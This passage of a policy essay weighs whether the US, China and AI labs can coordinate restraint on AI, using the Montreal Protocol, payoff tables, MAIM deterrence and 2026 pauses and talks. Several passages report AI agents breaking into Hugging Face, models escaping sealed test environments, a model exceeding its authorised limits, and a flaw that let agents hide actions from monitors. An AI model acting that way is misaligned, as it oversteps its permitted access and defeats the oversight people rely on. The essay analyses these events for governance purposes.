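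Cutting CFCs was easier than coordinating on AI in one important way, because the United States stood to gain even if it acted alone. Barrett cites a US government estimate that acting alone would bring the country more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. The most powerful party was therefore never in a prisoner's dilemma. This supports Downs and colleagues' doubt about the treaty's depth, though that doubt applies less to poorer countries, which had more urgent uses for their money.

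The treaty has also survived serious cheating. Members had agreed to stop producing CFC-11, which is used to make foam, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had been rising since about 2012. A year later, scientists using air samples from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

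The gas drifted across borders, so nobody had to enter a Chinese factory to discover this. A secret training run leaves no trace in the air. The discovery also took about six years, which was soon enough to protect the ozone layer but would probably be far too slow for a race to superintelligence.

### Could an AI agreement do the same?

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes something similar for AI. An international body would certify countries that regulate their developers properly. Members would refuse to sell specialised chips to uncertified countries or to buy goods from them that were made with the help of AI.

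Other proposals would have members share the benefits of AI or build it together. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), for example, proposes a project that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI and would share the benefits with all member states.

The breakout condition shows how such measures could help. In the earlier example, continued restraint was worth 10, a failed breakout 4 and a successful one 30. The changes below are invented, but they show which way each measure works:

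| Change to the agreement | Change to the values | Highest chance of success at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 23% |
| A cheat who is caught can buy no more chips | A failed breakout falls from 4 to 1 | 31% |
| Members share the benefits of safe AI | Restraint rises from 10 to 14 | 38% |
| Members build AI together, so a secret lead is worth less | A successful breakout falls from 30 to 20 | 38% |
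| All three | All of the above | 68% |

No single measure makes a great difference here, but all three together make the agreement much easier to keep, because inspectors would have to stop only 32 per cent of breakouts instead of 77 per cent.

Chips offer the most immediate leverage. But current American export controls restrict China whether or not it holds back on AI, so they give it no reason to hold back. To make the controls work like the Montreal Protocol, the United States would have to relax them when China complied and reimpose them if it cheated. China could reasonably doubt that a later American president would keep to such a bargain, and it is building its own chip industry so that it won't need one. Chips already delivered would also keep working after a cut-off. The threat of a cut-off is stronger against countries that can't make advanced chips at all.

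The United States would also need something to lose by breaking an agreement. It doesn't depend on China for chips, but Chinese firms process most of the world's rare-earth minerals, which electronics and weapons makers need. Beijing has already restricted exports of these minerals during trade disputes. If both governments could withhold something the other needed, each could punish the other for a breakout. But each would also have a reason to find other suppliers before breaking the agreement.

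A minimum-participation clause would help countries that fear being the only ones to slow down. For example, an agreement could take effect only once its members control 90 per cent of the world's AI chips. But the clause would not stop a member from cheating afterwards. The 90 per cent threshold also could not be reached without both the United States and China, so either could hold out for better terms.

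Sharing benefits works best when governments want wealth, medicine or safety, since all of them can have more of these at once. It works less well if they care mainly about being ahead, because they can't all lead. A joint project would reduce the advantage of a secret lead, but it would also teach each side what the others know. If one government then left, it could use that knowledge to start a rival project from a stronger position than before. The members would also have to decide who controlled the finished AI.

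### Sabotage without a treaty

Another proposal would change the payoffs without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, describe *mutual assured AI malfunction*. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, then move on to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres if that failed. The threat of sabotage would deter every state from making such a bid.

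Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to avoid false alarms. Deterrence is attractive because it requires neither trust nor a shared authority. It also bears on the breakout condition, because the threat lowers the chance that a secret project will succeed, which could help hold a treaty together.

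The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but the timing is different. A state with nuclear submarines can wait until its enemy has attacked and still retaliate. Sabotage has to come before the rival's AI is finished, so a state must know how close its rival is. If the rival's progress depends on a new algorithm, spies may not find out in time. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI argued that states would need a trigger for sabotage that is earlier and clearer than AI having begun to improve itself.

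The threat also has to be believable. Suppose a state would lose 10 if its rival's project succeeded, and puts the chance of success at 40 per cent. Its expected loss from doing nothing is then 4. If sabotage were certain to stop the project but had a 10 per cent chance of starting a war in which the state would lose 100, the expected loss would be 10. The state would do better to leave the project alone unless it could find a method with less than a 4 per cent chance of starting a war. Covert methods are less likely to start a war, but they may only delay a project, and the rival can repair the damage and hide its next data centre better.

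The threat of sabotage is therefore most believable when losing would be catastrophic, which is also when a false alarm would be most dangerous. A state that takes the threat seriously has reasons to disperse and conceal its projects, which would make a later inspection agreement harder to reach.

### When one side's politics change

Domestic political change can sometimes give rivals a chance to change the structure. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that arms control agreements between rivals become more likely when new leaders, cabinet changes or public unrest make a government's rivals less sure how it will behave. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, a broad total that includes terms the winners of wars imposed on the losers.

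Vaynman argues that uncertainty can lead states to cooperate, although most scholars expect it to make cooperation harder. In her account, a government that feels certain its rival will cheat won't negotiate. If a political change makes it less certain, an agreement with thorough inspections may be worth the risk, a path she calls *risking*. On the other path, *hedging*, states that used to trust each other informally become less sure and write down a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as data exchanges.

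Suppose restraint is worth 10 to a government if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the government loses 20 without inspections, or 5 with inspections that catch the cheating early. The government also loses 2 from the inspections themselves, in money spent and secrets exposed.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | Value of a deal without inspections | Value of a deal with inspections |
|---|---|---|
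| 90% | −17 | −5.5 |
| 50% | −5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 7 | 6.5 |

If the government thinks its rival is 90 per cent likely to cheat, it does best to refuse any deal. At 50 per cent, it should accept a deal with inspections, even though it thinks cheating is as likely as compliance. At 10 per cent, inspections are hardly worthwhile.

Vaynman opens with the example of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In September 1987 President Reagan's advisers met him in Miami and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate and how much inspection to demand. The previous winter, Gorbachev's advisers had studied Reagan's troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in Congress. Neither side could predict the other's politics, and Vaynman thinks this uncertainty probably made the treaty possible.

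Structural barriers may not survive a change of leaders, because what each side knows about the other is part of the structure. A new leader may have exactly the same interests as the last one, but for a while the other side can't be sure of that. A new president in Washington or a new leader in Beijing could therefore create a chance for an AI agreement, even if the newcomer were no friendlier.

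Neither government can arrange such a moment for its rival, and it may not last long, so an inspection scheme that takes years to develop has to be ready beforehand. The same instability can later undo an agreement, since the rival's next leader may be unpredictable too.

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, is more doubtful that anything will get the great powers to negotiate. He argues that their leaders, unlike their predecessors after the Cuban Missile Crisis, don't fear the consequences of failing to agree. A new crisis might frighten them, but one of them might instead conclude from it that brinkmanship works. He was writing about nuclear weapons, before the AI incidents of 2026 and the agreement on an incident channel. Those events suggest that a less frightening crisis can still lead to a limited agreement.

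### Who makes the first rule?

Every way of changing the structure, apart from sabotage and luck, needs somebody to create new rules. The main objection is that creating rules is itself a collective action problem. Ostrom quotes the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a trade union that relies on workers to punish colleagues who won't join. Punishing people is unpleasant, and all the members share the benefit, so each would rather leave it to someone else. The union could reward those who punish, but somebody would have to provide the rewards, which raises the same problem.

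Törbel's villagers stopped this regress by letting the official who monitored them keep half of every fine, which gave him a selfish reason to catch offenders. Counting the cows also took almost no extra work, because the cheese-makers needed the number anyway. An AI treaty could copy this by giving whistleblowers a share of any fine, or by relying on records that chip sellers and power companies already keep. These measures help people enforce a rule, but somebody still has to persuade the parties to adopt it.

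Small steps can make the structure easier to change. Groundwater users around Los Angeles were pumping so much that they risked drawing seawater into their wells. They settled their disputes one underground basin at a time, through negotiation and lawsuits. Ostrom reports that their arrangements were still working when a student of hers checked years later. In San Bernardino County, a water agency tried to settle the rights to a whole region in a single lawsuit, which began in 1966. The users disagreed about whether the region was one basin or several, and even about whether it was short of water. The suit stopped in 1974, and nobody had limited pumping there by the time Ostrom wrote.

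Rival AI powers could begin by sharing incident reports, move on to shared tests, and then try a short pause. If one side cheated, the other would lose little and could stop. Suppose there are ten steps, cheating at any step gains a side 5, and each later step is worth 2 to each side if they continue. A side that cheated at the first step would gain 5 and give up 18. At the eighth, it would still gain 5 but give up only 4, because two steps remain. If both sides can see this from the start, cooperation may break down at the earlier steps too, as in a repeated game with a known last round. To prevent this, they would need to keep adding steps so that cheating always lost them more than it gained.

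This approach fails when one of the steps is decisive. If an advance would let a party that cheats dominate its rival, cheating at that step might gain 30 instead of 5, and years of success with smaller steps would not remove the temptation. The approach can also fail because it is slow, since the time available to stop a breakout may be shrinking as chips accumulate. Finally, a government can restart a training run it has paused, but some steps can't be reversed, such as showing information to inspectors.

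Even the first step may be harder than it looks. Weisiger points out that a government that seems eager for arms control invites its rival to demand something in return. The more the Americans stress the importance of a hotline, the more China can show its resolve by not answering it. The United States and China also can't go to court to break a deadlock, as Californian water users could.

A powerful party can sometimes start the change alone. Olson noted that a group member that gains enough from a shared benefit will provide it whatever the others do. The United States was in that position over the ozone layer, according to its government's own figures. Something similar is possible in AI if one country has a clear lead. In the model of a moratorium between states described earlier, a leader can pause without trusting its rival if it thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough. A leader could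 also allow chip sales to smaller countries only if they accept safety rules.

That works less well on a close rival. A leader only a few months ahead can't slow down much without losing its lead, and a rival with its own chips can refuse the terms. Rules set by one side are also harder to enforce. According to *Popular information*, the Nobel Prize's summary of Ostrom's work, people are more likely to break rules that powerful insiders have dictated. If Washington designed an AI agreement alone and kept its lead under the terms, Beijing would have much the same reason to refuse it as Moscow had to refuse Baruch's plan.

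## Have AI developers and governments held back when rivals might not?

Nobody has tried a full agreement on AI yet, but since 2023 companies and governments have had many chances to hold back, and sometimes they have. How much these cases show about whether coordination is possible depends on why the company or government held back.

Suppose a company's AI agents break into another firm's computers. The company would probably pause to fix its security whatever its rivals did, because a second break-in could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. If it would be equally likely to pause whether coordination is impossible or only difficult, its pause is not evidence for either view.

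A more informative case would be a party giving up an advantage that a rival could take, on the understanding that the rival will do the same. People who think mutual restraint is unstable and people who think it is only difficult both expect many refusals. The first group predicts that no such bargain will be made, or that it will collapse once keeping it requires a large sacrifice. The second group expects a few such bargains at first, and more as the parties get better at checking each other's compliance.

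### Appeals and refusals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk, who signed it, announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done what the letter asked for a while without agreeing to it, but outsiders could not check.

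The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the main developers. But its signatories could not inspect or punish laboratories, so a laboratory that stopped would have had no assurance that the others would stop too. Without that assurance, the appeal would probably have failed in a stag hunt as well as in a prisoner's dilemma. Its failure is therefore mainly evidence that public pressure is not enough.

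In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is the clearest case of a developer abandoning a promise of restraint because of its rivals, and pessimists can fairly cite it. But Anthropic had promised to pause even if its rivals did not. A company that doubts its rivals may refuse to do that even in a stag hunt, where each company would prefer to pause if the others did. The new policy is therefore weak evidence about what Anthropic would do in a joint pause.

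Governments have also refused to hold back. In September 2026 Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", around the time of the summit covered in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A president who believes his country is ahead might say this whether or not a deal is possible, so one president's refusal is weak evidence of a structural barrier to coordination.

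### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The following month OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause covered its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

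OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also began to monitor its models much more closely, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored work requires. With the same number of chips, OpenAI can do only about 83 per cent as much of that work as a rival that doesn't monitor. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's example, this is like being seven weeks behind, and the handicap lasts as long as the rival doesn't monitor.

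Those are real sacrifices, but OpenAI had its own reasons to make them. Its agents had just attacked another company, and it suspected that its next model, Astra, would be much better at hacking. It didn't make its pause conditional on anyone else pausing. Fortune reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for work to begin on ways to coordinate such slowdowns between companies and between countries, which implies that the industry did not yet have them. He also spoke of the need to prepare for similar development "happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

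OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training all its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

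OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then the pause had been over for 22 days, twice as long as it had lasted, and anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have thought it was still on. The delay did no harm because no rival had agreed to wait, but a joint pause would need much faster notice. Outsiders also couldn't confirm all the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

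Late in September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This may have been OpenAI's most expensive act of restraint, because it gave up sales while rivals kept releasing models. But customers have little use for a product that does things they haven't authorised, and OpenAI might have been liable for any damage it caused. A company can also use an unreleased model internally to build the next one.

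Anthropic had similar trouble. Its models reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and got into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Two leading rivals thus held back part of their training in the same summer, but each was responding to its own accidents rather than coordinating with the other.

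### Did rivals gain from the pauses?

Two rivals went ahead with launches during OpenAI's second pause. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before it ended. Companies spend months training and testing such models, so both must have been well under way before OpenAI stopped, and the launches are poor evidence that anyone sped up to exploit the pause. A rival could have sped up secretly, but there is no public sign of it.

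How much ground OpenAI lost depends on how close its rivals were. The AI Futures Project puts a follower such as China four to eight months behind the leader. Even if OpenAI had made no progress for 11 days, such a follower would have closed only 5 to 9 per cent of the gap. Eleven days matter more against an American competitor that is a few weeks behind or already level. OpenAI later complained of a competitive disadvantage, and it may have had one, but the August pause can't have set it back very far, since the company began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

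The pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes stop while its rivals continue. They are weak evidence about whether one would pause for a year or more, because it would lose more ground and its own safety problems might no longer be a sufficient reason to wait.

### Pledges to let outsiders in

After the attack on Hugging Face, several prominent safety experts signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter calling on countries to coordinate the speed of AI development. On 12 September Amodei took up the idea in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies probably began with this step because a company can admit evaluators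 without knowing what its competitors will do.

Companies have usually let outsiders test a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who follow training could also shorten the time it takes to detect a violation of an agreement between companies.

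In October Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything, because some information would help criminals and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A competitor would need the commercially sensitive information to confirm that Anthropic was keeping to a slower pace. An evaluator could see it and report only the conclusion, much as the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would do for states.

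OpenAI's evaluators have narrower terms. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so.

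Pessimists would expect a company to narrow its pledge in this way once it has to act on it. Still, no law required OpenAI to let in outside evaluators, and METR will be able to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings.

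The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reprints a CNBC article. OpenAI denies this. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

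On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to maintain internal controls and to work with an external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing". The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. A company that signs gives up some privacy but keeps its position relative to rivals, and would have little to gain by breaking the agreement.

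### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, in Woodside, California. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that at the follow-up in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Even so, Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

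Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it didn't seem very interested. It changed its mind in the spring of 2026, when Mythos, a new Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities, alarmed both governments. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to resume talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials supported the talks because Washington could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade people in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to disclose as little as possible.

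In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up an incident channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists the same two commitments as the White House. Neither account defines what counts as an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

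Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set up a working channel, each government would first need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably employ technical staff to run the channel.

The exchange planned for November took place, at least between the leaders, when Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans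 in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. They would also have to decide which actions count as major.

Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Few generals would want a machine to run a war, so the agreement may require little that the two governments wouldn't have done anyway.

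### Which steps gave something up?

The table grades the steps by their cost, how long they lasted, whether outsiders could check them and whether they depended on rivals:

| Step | Cost to the party | Length | Could outsiders check it? | Did it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Moderate: delayed research | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Hardly | No |
| OpenAI's September pause | Moderate: no training of its best models | 11 days | Hardly | No |
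| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Possibly high: lost sales | No end date announced | The release, but not internal use | No |
| Anthropic's paused training environments | Unclear | Several weeks | Hardly | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Low to moderate: some secrecy | Four months for Apollo's pilot | Partly, through published reports | Partly: Altman matched Amodei |
| White House Accord | Low | No end date | Partly, through auditors | Companies signed together, but may leave freely |
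| US–China incident channel | Low: some secrecy | Governments were still setting it up in November | Only if an incident becomes known in other ways | Yes |
| Human control of military AI | Low | No end date | No | Yes |

When AI developers and governments made large sacrifices to hold back, they did so regardless of what rivals did. They gave up little in the steps that depended on rivals. No one has yet agreed to give up an important advantage in AI on condition that a rival do the same, so no such agreement has been broken.

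We would see this if mutual restraint were impossible whenever it required real sacrifice. We would also see it a few months into a difficult negotiation, because cautious rivals would start with steps that required little sacrifice. The evaluator pledges come closest to a test. One company moved first, its main competitor promised to follow, and both have now let in outside evaluators, but the terms make it hard to tell whether the companies matched each other.

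### Is this all the relationship can carry?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its modest results might be close to the most that the current relationship between the United States and China could allow, VOA reports. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

Part of this obstacle would remain under other leaders as long as the gap between the United States and China stayed small. An agreement that froze both countries where they are would take away China's chance to catch up, and one that let China catch up would cost the United States its lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks, but he calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What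 to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The November meeting mostly supports McGuire's view. It produced an understanding that neither side can verify, in the same week that the United States tightened its chip controls. McGuire did expect smaller benefits from the talks, which could help each government understand the risks better and build some confidence between them.

The limit has moved before, though. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal discussions of AI governance with China. Four months later the two governments had agreed to a regular dialogue. Neither country had changed its leader, but new evidence of danger had emerged, first from Mythos and then from agents that attacked real organisations. McGuire's claim is about present conditions, which another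 serious incident could change, although it might make the two governments less willing to cooperate if either suspected a deliberate attack.

The incident channel could be a better test than another summit. Triolo expects that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese network and Washington told Beijing before Beijing noticed, the United States would be admitting a failure and revealing something about its technology. That would be a small sacrifice, but the first that either government had made expecting the other to do the same.
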